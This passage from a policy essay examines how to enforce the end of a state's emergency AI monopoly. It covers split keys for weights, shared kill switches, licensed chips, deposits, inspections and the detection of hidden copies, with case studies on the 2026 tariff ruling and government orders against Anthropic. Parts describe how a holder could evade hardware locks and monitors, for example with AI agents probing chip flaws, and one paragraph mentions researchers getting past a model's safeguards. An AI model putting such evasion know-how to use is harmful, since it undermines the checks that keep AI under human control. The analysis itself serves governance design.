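- The first and third are two steps apart. They subtract 10 from 5 and get −5, which equals 6, so each step is 3, and again 10 − 3 = 7.

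One party alone learns nothing about the secret. The first party knows that the line has the value 10 at x = 1, but each of the eleven possible secrets has exactly one slope that fits, so the party can't rule any of them out. To require six parties instead of two, the method uses a curve that six points determine. A real system would use very large numbers, and the secret would be the key that decrypts the weights, because the weights themselves are far too large to handle this way.

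The mathematics is sound, but the scheme protects a model only while nobody is using it. A computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model. If the holder controls that computer, its engineers may be able to copy the decrypted file, and they would then never need the other parties' shares again. The holder also had the weights in readable form while training the model, so the other parties would need to control the training computers from the beginning.

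Secure enclaves could narrow this gap. An enclave is a protected area of a chip that hides data even from the chip's owner, so it could decrypt the weights without revealing them. Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI data centres, already contains one. But Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that current versions do not yet cover work spread over several chips, and the largest training runs use thousands. Researchers have also repeatedly broken the older enclaves in Intel's processors, for instance by timing their calculations.

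The holder could also use an unlocked model to train a new one that the key does not apply to. Patell and Guest call this the succession problem. To prevent it, each of the others would also have to approve any large training run with a cryptographic signature before it could start. Ansari rates this idea as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype or worked out who should choose the signatories and what happens when one does not reply.

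Split keys are most useful, then, for models that the project has finished and put away, and for handing the weights over later to whoever the ruling body names. But even there, if six of nine founders must agree to unlock the weights, any four can prevent it, so a holder with three loyal allies could stop the handover.

### Shared kill switches

MacAskill's proposal also spreads the project's data centres across the founders' territory, half of them in the United States, and gives the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. The switches are meant to guard against American defection, for example if the United States took full control of the data centres after creating AGI. Their main advantage is that a founder with 2% of the shares could use them without a vote, even when the founders could not reach a two-thirds majority.

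How much a switch can do depends on where the computers are. A government can cut the power to a data centre on its own soil without special technology. A foreign leader's switch in a Texas data centre works only as long as American engineers leave it connected. So the switches could probably shut down only half of the holder's computing power, and any copies of the weights would remain.

Because the United States might reject shared switches, the note also offers a milder version, which it credits to Lukas Finnveden. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its own at any time if it believed that others were breaking the agreement. This is easier to accept, because no country can damage another's property. It may also be a weaker deterrent, because a government that destroys its own chips loses an expensive asset and its share of the AI, so it might well hesitate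 on the day of the order.

The founders would also have to decide how many of them must agree to shut the project down. If any one of nine can do so, and each has a 1% chance per year of doing it by mistake or malice, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is about 9% a year. If six must agree, wrongful shutdowns become very unlikely, but any four can protect the holder by refusing. Requiring three seems a better compromise, because three governments are unlikely to make the same mistake independently, and the holder would need six others to side with it to prevent a shutdown.

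### Chips that need a licence

Engineers could also build the lock into the chips, so that it would work in whatever country the chips are. Each chip would need a current licence, a short message that an authority signs cryptographically and that expires after a set time. Unless the authority issued a new licence, the chip would then slow down or stop. Unlike a legal expiry date, this would reduce the computing power of a mandate holder that ignored it.

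Ansari describes several designs. In one, which RAND calls offline licensing, a chip whose licence has expired runs at 1% of its normal performance, so a million such chips would do the work of 10,000. In another, by Petrie, thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip, and each controls circuitry the chip needs. Each block counts down an allowance as the chip works, and when the allowance runs out, the circuitry produces faults. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion. An attacker trying to defeat the lock physically would have to tamper with the blocks one by one.

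*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), in which the manufacturer seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. This "guarantee processor" can enforce rules about what the chip does, such as a limit on the size of a training run. If anybody tries to open the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys and can also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The power to change the rules could belong to the chip's owner alone or to a group of states. For a mandate, the rules could allow large training runs until a certain date and forbid them afterwards unless most of the group signed an extension.

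Who signs the licences matters more than the circuitry. If the United States held the mandate and the US Department of Commerce issued the licences, the holder would be licensing itself. Several governments would have to sign them instead. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote shut-off is political, since many states would refuse to give anyone that much leverage over them. Ansari also notes that nobody has produced a detailed design for dividing the authority.

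None of these mechanisms exists as a product in 2026. Ansari classes off-switches, licences and FlexHEGs as still needing research and development. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls FlexHEGs conceptual and recommends pursuing offline licensing in parallel. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take four more years to spread widely enough. If the firms started now, the mechanisms would be widespread enough some time between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034, years after Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace the best AI researchers.

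The wait could be shorter for a single fast-growing project. If a holder doubled its stock of chips every year, three quarters of its chips would be new after two years, and the grantors could require every new chip to carry the lock. But the quarter without locks would be as large as the entire original stock. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says more generally that chips without these features will stay in use long after new generations include them.

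The most concrete recent engineering is in Ma and Forzani's *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), which simulated an older Nvidia chip, the A100, and restricted parts of its memory system while it ran typical AI calculations. Cutting a resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80%, and the mechanism needed very little extra circuitry. It could respond to a signed command from an outside authority. An 80% cut is much milder than RAND's 99%, and a holder with five times as many chips could make up for it. The work is also a simulation, and it assumes that the adversary cannot alter the chip's hardware, which a state with its own chip industry might be able to do.

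American legislation is moving toward tracking chips but stops well short of locking them. The Chip Security Act, which Congress is considering for the annual defence bill, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that a demonstration on H100s has already shown this can be done by timing signals. The chip industry's association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a group of bills on chip sales to China to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses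 Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

In 2025 Reuters reported that Foster originally wanted regulators to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. The draft that CSIS, a Washington research institute, examined in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* is more limited. It avoids mandatory kill switches, prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process, and leaves throttling to a later feasibility study. The committee text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) applies to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, so an American holder's chips at home would be exempt.

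*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes requiring new chips to prove their location in order to function. This would be a useful interim step toward licensed chips, because a chip that stops working when it cannot prove its location already contains most of what a licensed chip needs. A mandate's drafters could ask for such chips years before a full FlexHEG is ready.

### Deposits and chips abroad

While those chips are in development, the grantors can use an older method, an escrow deposit that a third party returns only if the holder obeys the order. In the earlier example, the holder was 50 better off defying the order once its position had improved. A deposit of 50 removes that advantage if a defiant holder is sure to lose it. The deposit will look excessive on the day of the grant, because the holder still intends to obey and the sum is half of what control is then worth.

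Patell and Guest point out that someone has to decide when to return a deposit, and that a patient depositor might wait for repayment and break its promise the next day. These problems are less serious for a mandate than for the open-ended promise of restraint that they discuss, because handing over power is a definite task. The custodian could return part of the deposit after the handover and keep the rest for several years, in case a hidden copy of the model turns up.

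The amount is harder to settle, because growth driven by AI may make any fixed sum trivial. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A government seems unlikely to give up supreme power to recover artefacts, so increasing the deposit seems better.

The holder might also take the deposit back by force. The custodian can respond by destroying the assets at the first sign of an attack, so the holder would have to strike the custodian at the same time as its other targets. Destruction works for chips and gold but less well for a bank balance, which a hostile holder might restore on its own books.

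Chips are probably the best asset to deposit. The holder would keep a large share of its chips in a country it does not control and use them over the network to train and run its models. It loses little while it complies, so the arrangement can last as long as the mandate. If it defies the order, the host country seizes or destroys the chips. Their value also rises with the value of AI, which solves much of the problem of making the deposit large enough.

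Suppose the value of control is proportional to the number of chips the holder can use. In the example, that value has to fall from 140 to 90 before the holder obeys, so about 36% of the chips must be abroad if seizure is certain. If half are abroad, as in MacAskill's proposal, the holder obeys as long as it thinks the chance of seizure is at least 71%. The real relationship is surely less simple. The weights and half the chips might be worth much more than half the value of full control, especially if the holder could soon build replacements.

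This arrangement needs no new technology, but the host must be willing to act against a more powerful country. Several hosts are therefore safer than one, and they should be countries that the holder cannot easily invade or bribe. The agreement must also limit how many chips the holder may add at home, because otherwise the share abroad shrinks every month without the holder breaching the agreement.

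### Automatic penalties

A host government may be afraid to enforce the order when the time comes. Patell and Guest discuss a way to remove the need for that decision, called automatic degradation. Credible evidence of a violation would trigger a mechanism that locks or destroys some of the violator's important assets, such as AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure. Their toy example is a switch that cuts the power supply of crucial military data centres. The lock could last for a fixed period, so that the parties can negotiate how severe it is.

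In their case the trigger would be an American first strike, which a machine would have to recognise and an enemy might try to fake. With a mandate, the mechanism only has to check whether a valid renewal has arrived by a certain date. A renewal is hard to forge without the signatories' keys, and there is no dispute about what the evidence means.

However, an enemy might block a genuine renewal. Patell and Guest observe that blocking a signal is often easier than faking one. If the mandate exists because of an attack, the attacker could jam the renewal so that the holder's own safeguards disable its defences. Licences that officials deliver by hand would reduce this danger, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that chips can check a licence without a network connection. A grace period of some weeks would also help, but it would give a defiant holder the same weeks to prepare.

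It is also unclear whether anyone should be able to stop the penalty once it has begun. If someone can, a powerful holder of the mandate will pressure them to do it, but if no one can, a mistake could be disastrous. A penalty that starts small and grows would make the choice easier. The chips might drop to 80% of normal speed in the first week and slow further each week after that, which leaves time to correct an error and still penalizes delay.

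### Misuse by the keyholders, and a holder that can break the locks

These devices give power to the keyholders, who may abuse it. Six founders could use their shares to unlock the weights for themselves. A government whose signature is needed for renewal could demand trade concessions or territory in return, and its bargaining position would be strongest when the danger was greatest. In the worst case, the keyholders disable the holder's AI during a real emergency, because they have misjudged the danger or one of them supports the adversary.

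A holder can fairly ask for protection against this. The parties could appoint more keyholders than they need, from countries with different interests, so that no single refusal matters. They could also treat defensive systems separately. Ordinary cyber defence and medical services might keep running on older models after a shutdown, while the chips for training new models stop. The grantors would lose little by this, since they mainly need to stop the holder's lead from growing. But somebody would have to decide in advance which systems count as defensive, and the holder will want to include many.

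The opposite danger is that the locks are too weak. By the day of the order, the holder has better AI than anyone else and has had years to study the locks. It could search for flaws in the chips, steal key shares from the keyholders' computers or design replacement chips without locks. Ansari describes automated tools that, without human help, rediscovered weaknesses in small secure enclaves that people had first found by hand. A holder with millions of capable AI agents could search far more thoroughly. Patell and Guest point out that the coded locks states have long put on nuclear weapons restrain unauthorised individuals but not the military as a whole, which owns the locks.

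For this reason Ansari argues that governments should not aim for a lock that no state can break. The realistic standard is hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does. Such hardware cannot stop a determined great power from breaking it, but it can reveal a breach while the holder still partly depends on others. Detection would be most useful early in the mandate, which is a reason to have inspectors examine the locks from the first month and to treat any tampering as grounds for ending the mandate immediately.

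Replacing the locked systems would also take the holder time. Patell and Guest note that building alternatives outside the agreement is itself costly, which discourages evasion somewhat. To escape the locks, a holder would need new data centres, new chips or a new model, and the foreign half of its computing power could be shut off while it built them. Chips on foreign soil are the hardest part of the arrangement to overcome with better software, because a host that fears losing control of them can still cut the power by hand.

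## Writing an order whose breach can be detected

An enforceable order names the acts it requires, and outsiders need some way to see whether each act has happened. Nobody can check whether a holder has obeyed an order to "end the mandate", because it doesn't say what the holder has to do. A government could repeal the emergency law, announce that the mandate was over, and go on training its AI in the same buildings with the same staff.

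| What the holder has | Return, share or destroy | How outsiders would know |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Return, by repealing the grant | The repeal is public, but officials may use other laws to the same effect |
| The ban on competitors | Lift | A rival buys chips and trains a model, and nobody stops it |
| Exclusive access to the models | Share | Outside users get the same model as the holder's own staff |
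| Model weights | Share a copy, or delete the known ones | Inspectors can check a copy they receive but can't rule out another |
| Compute | Return, transfer or destroy | Inspectors count the chips and compare the total with sales records |
| Seconded staff | Return to their employers | Payrolls and private interviews |
| Secret programmes | Disclose, then close or transfer | Missing chips, odd budgets, whistleblowers; never with certainty |

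Some of these need a practical test as well as a legal one, because a government can repeal the ban on competitors and then never approve the permits they need to build a data centre. If the AI was dangerous enough to justify a monopoly, giving the weights to every rival may bring the danger back. The ruling body might therefore prefer to give one copy to a custodian, perhaps under a split key, and let others use the model through the custodian.

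### Copies

A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights) takes up about a terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. It fits on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabyte a second can copy it in about 17 minutes. Inspectors can watch an engineer wipe a drive, but they cannot tell from this whether other copies exist.

Cryptography helps only a little. A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, changes if any part of the file changes. Comparing fingerprints can confirm that the holder has delivered the same model it has been running. It can't reveal a copy hidden in a safe, and a little extra training would change that copy's fingerprint, so the copy wouldn't match even if someone found it.

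Patell and Guest call an action a *foreclosure guarantee* if it makes a later abuse very difficult or impossible. Crushing a chip comes close, since nobody can use that chip again, but deleting weights does not, because the other states can't know that the holder can no longer use them.

Running the model is much harder to hide. The chips have to hold all the weights in fast memory, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes, so running one copy of a model with a terabyte of weights takes at least 13 of them. A holder that wants to run millions of AI agents needs large data centres, with the power and cooling to match, so inspectors should watch those.

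Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. As with split keys, these measures have to start before training. Otherwise a holder could obey the rest of the order, keep a copy of the weights on one drive, and load the model again when the holder next has enough chips. Inspectors would therefore have to keep monitoring the chips for years after the deletion.

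### What inspectors can check

Scher and Thiergart surveyed how two governments, such as those of the United States and China, could check each other's AI development. Finding the chips is the most practical part. Inspectors could start almost immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Inspections would be less intrusive if chips reported their own location, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its position.

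Checking what the chips are doing is harder. A data centre could keep a register of every job, and inspectors could re-run a sample to see whether the register is accurate. The data centre would then have to show that the chip-hours not accounted for in the register are too few for a forbidden training run.

That is a demanding standard. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s and the register accounts for 95% of their time. If each chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the unaccounted hours allow roughly 2 × 10²² operations a day. In under seven weeks, that adds up to 10²⁴, the limit Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose for any training run in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴.

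Re-running jobs also requires a computing facility that both sides trust not to leak their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Measuring power use is less intrusive but probably can't reliably distinguish training from other work. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links internally and very slow ones to the outside. Text answers are small enough to pass through the slow links, but training across many groups requires far more traffic. A ruling body could use such limits to stop training without shutting down medical services.

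Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many AI agreements even at short notice. Most of the methods they describe still needed years of research in 2024, but physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. However, they assume strong political will and some participation by the country under inspection, and a holder that means to defy the order would refuse to let inspectors in. The mandate should therefore require the holder to admit inspectors from the first day.

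### Proving that nothing is hidden

Checking a known data centre is a limited task, since inspectors can pick a computing job at random and examine it. But they would have to search everywhere to show that no secret data centre exists.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of looking for buildings. Few companies make the chips, so inspectors can compare the number sold with the number they find. Secret sites are hard to spot, and it is becoming more feasible to train a model across several small ones.

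But even good accounts leave a large gap. If a holder has two million H100s and inspectors can't find 1% of them, the 20,000 missing chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours at the rate assumed above.

Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen chips would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the limit works well against a single hidden training site, but a hundred such sites that cooperated perfectly could get there in two weeks. The limit also does less to stop someone from running a copy of a model, because 16 H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run the terabyte model.

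Repeated searches help, up to a point. Suppose inspectors begin with a 20% suspicion that a secret site exists, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it does. One search that finds nothing lowers the suspicion to 11%, and three lower it to 3%. This assumes that the searches are independent, and they may not be. If the first satellite survey misses a site, for instance because it is inside an ordinary factory, the next two will probably miss it too.

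A ruling body should therefore write an order it can enforce without proving that a hidden system exists. It can require the holder to account for its chips and admit inspectors, and treat a large unexplained gap in the count or a refusal to let inspectors in as a breach in itself. This is hard on an honest holder with poor records, so the mandate should require the holder to keep good records, and the remains of broken chips, from the start.

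### What no order can take back

Engineers who have built the most capable AI will remember how they did it and which expensive experiments failed. Returning them to their former employers spreads this knowledge, which may be useful, but the holder keeps whatever its remaining staff know. That knowledge also makes taking away chips less effective. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms and data rapidly increase what a developer can achieve with a fixed amount of computing, so a former holder with the best methods could rebuild its model with fewer chips than a rival would need. For this reason, they would restrict some AI research, which can slow new discoveries but does not remove what the holder's staff already know.

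Inspectors can watch the holder dismantle a weapon that its AI designed, but the design survives. Cyberweapons are files, so they raise the same problem as weights. The exception is a cyberweapon that depends on a secret flaw in other people's software. If the holder reports the flaw, the software's makers can repair it, and the weapon loses most of its value even if copies survive. An order should require such reports. It could also require the holder to publish medical and industrial inventions, which would let others benefit from them but would not take the benefit away from the holder.

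Lifting the ban also does not restore the time that rivals lost, so they remain behind. The ruling body could give them access to the holder's model, or forbid the holder to train a better one until they catch up. Giving access is quicker but spreads a dangerous capability. Such a pause in training avoids that, but inspectors would have to verify it for years, and the holder will object that a hostile state outside the agreement could overtake everyone in the meantime.

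### The tariff ruling of 2026

A holder can also comply only in form, doing everything the order requires but keeping the power by another route. In a well-documented example from the United States, President Trump had imposed tariffs under an emergency law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held that this law does not authorise tariffs, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026).

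The government obeyed quickly. The ruling came at 10 a.m. on a Friday, according to the law firm Wiley's *Trump Imposes Section 122 Tariffs After Halting IEEPA Tariffs* (2026). The same day, the president signed an order, *Ending Certain Tariff Actions* (Federal Register, 2026), that ended the duties under nine earlier executive orders and required agencies to stop collecting them "as soon as practicable". According to the National Law Review, the customs service set collection to end at 12 a.m. on 24 February, which was 86 hours after the ruling.

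But the order kept the national emergencies in effect, and every measure under them except the duties. A separate order that day continued to deny duty-free entry to low-value parcels. The trade court later upheld the end of that exemption under the same emergency law, according to Law360's *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break*.

The president also signed a replacement that day. The Trump administration's *Imposing a Temporary Import Surcharge To Address Fundamental International Payments Problems* (2026) put a 10% tax on most imports for 150 days, with exceptions such as energy and medicines. It relied on Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026) that no president had used that section before. The tax was justified partly by the annual deficit in goods trade, which was also the subject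 of one of the nine orders. It took effect at 12:01 a.m. on 24 February, one minute after the old duties stopped.

Section 122 allows such a tax for only 150 days unless Congress extends it, so the government needed another legal basis by July. On 12 March the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation into whether 60 economies ban imports made with forced labour, according to the law firm Kelley Drye. On 23 July it imposed duties of 10% or 12.5% on all 60, which together supply 99.4% of American imports, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet*. EY's *USTR takes final action imposing tariffs on 60 trading partners* (2026) gives their starting time as 12:01 a.m. on 24 July, the same minute the surcharge lapsed. Morgan Lewis' *US Administration Rebuilds Global Tariff Program Under Section 301* (2026) judges that the new duties preserve much of the old programme's structure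 and economic effect.

The courts were much slower. On 7 May the trade court declared the surcharge unlawful, and the government appealed the next day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Appeals Latest Legal Setback to His Tariff Regime Rollout* (2026). The decision protected only three importers, while everyone else kept paying, and an appeals court suspended even that protection, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Section 122 tariff remains in place following appeals court ruling*. In late September small importers were back in the trade court to challenge the July duties, which they considered a workaround, according to News From The States' *Trump used impossible foreign labor standards as tariff workaround, small businesses say* (2026).

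The government began paying tariff refunds around 11 May and had returned about $100 billion by the end of July, according to Xinhua's *Trump administration hands back 100 billion USD in tariff refunds* (2026). ABC News' *Trump administration pays out milestone $100 billion in tariff refunds* (2026) put the total owed at $166 billion. Even though the government could count and repay this debt, 40% was still outstanding after five months.

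The Supreme Court had ruled on only one law, so none of this defied it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) listed five other statutes that allow the president or an agency to impose tariffs. The replacements also constrained the government, since Section 122 caps the rate at 15% and the forced-labour investigation took more than four months. Still, many importers paid one broad tariff on 23 February and a different one the next day.

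A court that interprets one statute can hardly avoid this, but a body that ends an AI mandate may be free to forbid the activity itself, whatever law, agency or company the holder uses. Without such a ban, a government could close its emergency AI project and reopen it in the defence ministry, or sell the data centres to a friendly company and rent them back. The order should also end the declared emergency, so that the holder can't use it to justify the next measure.

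### A worked order

The following order is an illustration with invented dates and quantities. The holder is a state with two million AI chips and one leading model. Inspectors already have access to its declared data centres. The ruling body ends the mandate on 3 March 2031.

| Deadline | What the holder must do | Test | Sign of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2031 | Stop all training runs above 10²² operations, whichever agency or company runs them | Inspectors compare job registers with network traffic | A run continues, records have gaps, or guards turn inspectors away |
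| 10 March | Repeal the ban on competitors and end the declared emergency | The repeal is public, and rivals get their permits within 30 days | A new rule has the same effect, or the permits don't arrive |
| 31 March | Declare every chip, site, secret programme and copy of the weights | Inspectors compare the list with chip makers' sales records | More than 2,000 chips are missing, or an undeclared site turns up |
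| 14 April | Deliver the model to a custodian | The custodian compares its fingerprint with that of the model in use | The fingerprints differ |
| 30 May | Transfer all chips except those for approved public services | Inspectors count and seal them | Chips are missing, or a seal is broken |
| 30 June | Release all seconded staff | Inspectors check payrolls and interview staff in private | The same team reappears at a contractor |
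| 31 July | Delete all declared copies of the weights outside the approved services | Inspectors watch and keep the drives | A drive is missing, or engineers wiped it before inspectors arrived |
| Until March 2036 | Admit inspectors to any site within 48 hours | Inspectors choose sites without warning | The holder refuses or delays entry |

Training stops first because each further day of it increases the holder's lead. The limit of 10²² operations comes from Scher and colleagues, who would require approval and monitoring above that level. Each step has a date because a holder can argue for months about what "as soon as practicable" means.

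The order allows 2,000 chips to be missing, which is only 0.1% of the total. That many chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, but a stricter limit might put an honest holder in breach over clerical errors. For a similar reason, the order requires the holder to delete the copies it has declared, but not to prove that no others exist. No holder could prove that, and one that is certain to fail has little reason to cooperate with the rest of the order.

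A precise list also encourages the holder to look for whatever the list omits. The words "whichever agency or company runs them" are meant to prevent this, but applying them requires judgement, and the holder will dispute how they apply. The ruling body should therefore appoint a standing panel to decide within days whether a new programme is the old one under another name. The trade court took 72 days to rule on the import surcharge, and a holder could train a new model in that time.

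## Enforcement by courts, legislatures and budgets

Even a well-written order needs somebody to enforce it, which is much easier against a company than against a government.

### The order against Anthropic in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon told the US government on 11 June, and by the next morning officials wanted the new model withdrawn.

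According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials first tried asking, and talked to Anthropic for hours on Friday without success. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The models were still online when the deadline passed.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. He warned of criminal and civil penalties, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut everybody off. The programmer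 Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that Fable stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Under a separate regulation, the department can tell a company that it needs a licence if its product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

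Applying these powers to Fable was legally doubtful. The department had never treated access to a model as an export, and in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 it had told companies that using software remotely was not an export. It often sends private letters of this kind to chip exporters, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground".

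Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it anyway. It had a lot to lose, because investors had recently valued it at $965 billion and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, pointed out that the order could put off buyers. Obeying also let Anthropic keep most of its business, since its older models stayed on sale. In the two-date model, R was high, S was very large, and p was close to 1 because any customer could see whether Fable still answered.

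The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected organisations, which included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. He wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", as quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026). Bove reported that Lutnick also confirmed the change publicly. Users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

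By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, a share of its computing power and staff for joint research. An Anthropic customer had sued to overturn the order, but the Commerce Department withdrew the order before the courts decided whether it was lawful.

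Lutnick's order would have been harder to enforce if it had demanded more. Anthropic had to stop serving two models, but it kept their weights, its chips and its engineers. A company with a long lead could bargain harder, particularly if the government's own departments depended on its AI, but the government could still arrest its executives and cut off its electricity.

The powers used to enforce an order against a company would also let a government take over the monopoly instead of ending it. In February 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply its AI without restrictions. Whoever enforces an order should therefore have to pass the AI's weights to the custodian that the ruling body names, and should have no right to use them.

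### What a court can do to a government

A court that rules against a government usually issues an injunction, which orders named officials or agencies to do something or to stop doing it. Anyone who disobeys can be held in contempt of court. For civil contempt, a judge can impose a fine that grows every day or jail the person until they comply. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience with a fixed fine or sentence.

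A growing fine soon becomes unbearable for a company. In 2023 Twitter was late in handing over data under a search warrant. A federal judge told it that the fine would be $50,000 for the first day and would double every day after that. Twitter complied three days late and owed $350,000. At that rate, a company worth $965 billion would owe more than its entire value by the 25th day.

A government has much less to fear from fines, because taxpayers would pay them and the officials who chose to disobey would lose nothing. Judges also disagree about whether they can fine the United States, because it is immune from claims for money unless Congress has consented.

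Jail would affect officials directly, but a judge needs somebody to make the arrest, which in the federal courts is the job of the US marshals. The law requires them to carry out court orders, but they belong to the Justice Department, whose head the president can dismiss. The prosecutors who normally bring criminal contempt cases work there too. If the prosecutors refuse, a judge can appoint a private lawyer to bring the case. The rules also let judges appoint somebody other than a marshal to serve court papers, but that person probably couldn't get past the guards at a military data centre. The president can also pardon anyone convicted of criminal contempt, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1925.

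Officials rarely pay compensation personally, because courts hold most of them liable only if they broke clearly established law. In 1982 the Supreme Court gave presidents complete immunity from damages for official acts, and in 2024 it gave them broad immunity from prosecution for such acts.

Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, reported in a 2018 study that federal judges sometimes found federal agencies in contempt, but that higher courts almost never let a fine or jail sentence stand. He thinks the finding itself has an effect because it shames officials and their lawyers. If he is right, contempt works best on a government whose officials care what judges think of them, and such a government is less likely to defy a court.

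### How often the US government obeys

In July 2025 *The Washington Post* examined 337 lawsuits against the Trump administration. Judges had ruled against the government in 165 of them. In 57 of those, just over a third, the government was accused of defying the court or frustrating its oversight. Some of the accusations are disputed, so the count probably overstates outright defiance.

In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, listed 96 court orders that the immigration agency ICE had violated in 74 cases that month. In February the Justice Department reviewed about 550 immigration cases in New Jersey and admitted to more than 50 violations, roughly one for every ten cases. Many were missed deadlines or detainee transfers that judges had forbidden.

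These were mostly routine orders about individual detainees, and overworked government lawyers broke some of them by accident. A ruling that ended an AI monopoly would get far more attention, but attention doesn't guarantee quick compliance. On 10 April 2025 the Supreme Court told the government to facilitate the return of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom it had wrongly deported to El Salvador. He came back 57 days later. The government stopped collecting the emergency tariffs within four days of losing in the same court, but it had a replacement ready.

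Making officials answer personally to a court does seem to help. Schiltz had ordered the acting head of ICE, Todd Lyons, to appear in court and explain why he should not be held in contempt for failing to give a detainee a hearing. The agency released the man before the date, and Schiltz cancelled the appearance. An order that ends an AI mandate should name the officials responsible for each step, so a judge knows whom to summon.

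### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the fullest test of a court's power over the executive on AI. The company let the military use Claude but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth gave it until 27 February 2026 to allow all lawful uses, and it refused. That afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

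Anthropic sued on 9 March, and Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended these measures 17 days later. Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* reports that the Pentagon's technology chief responded that the ban still stood. But in her final judgment on 27 August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Lin found that the government had been complying with her injunction for more than five months. She held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and she refused to let it delay her new order by even a week.

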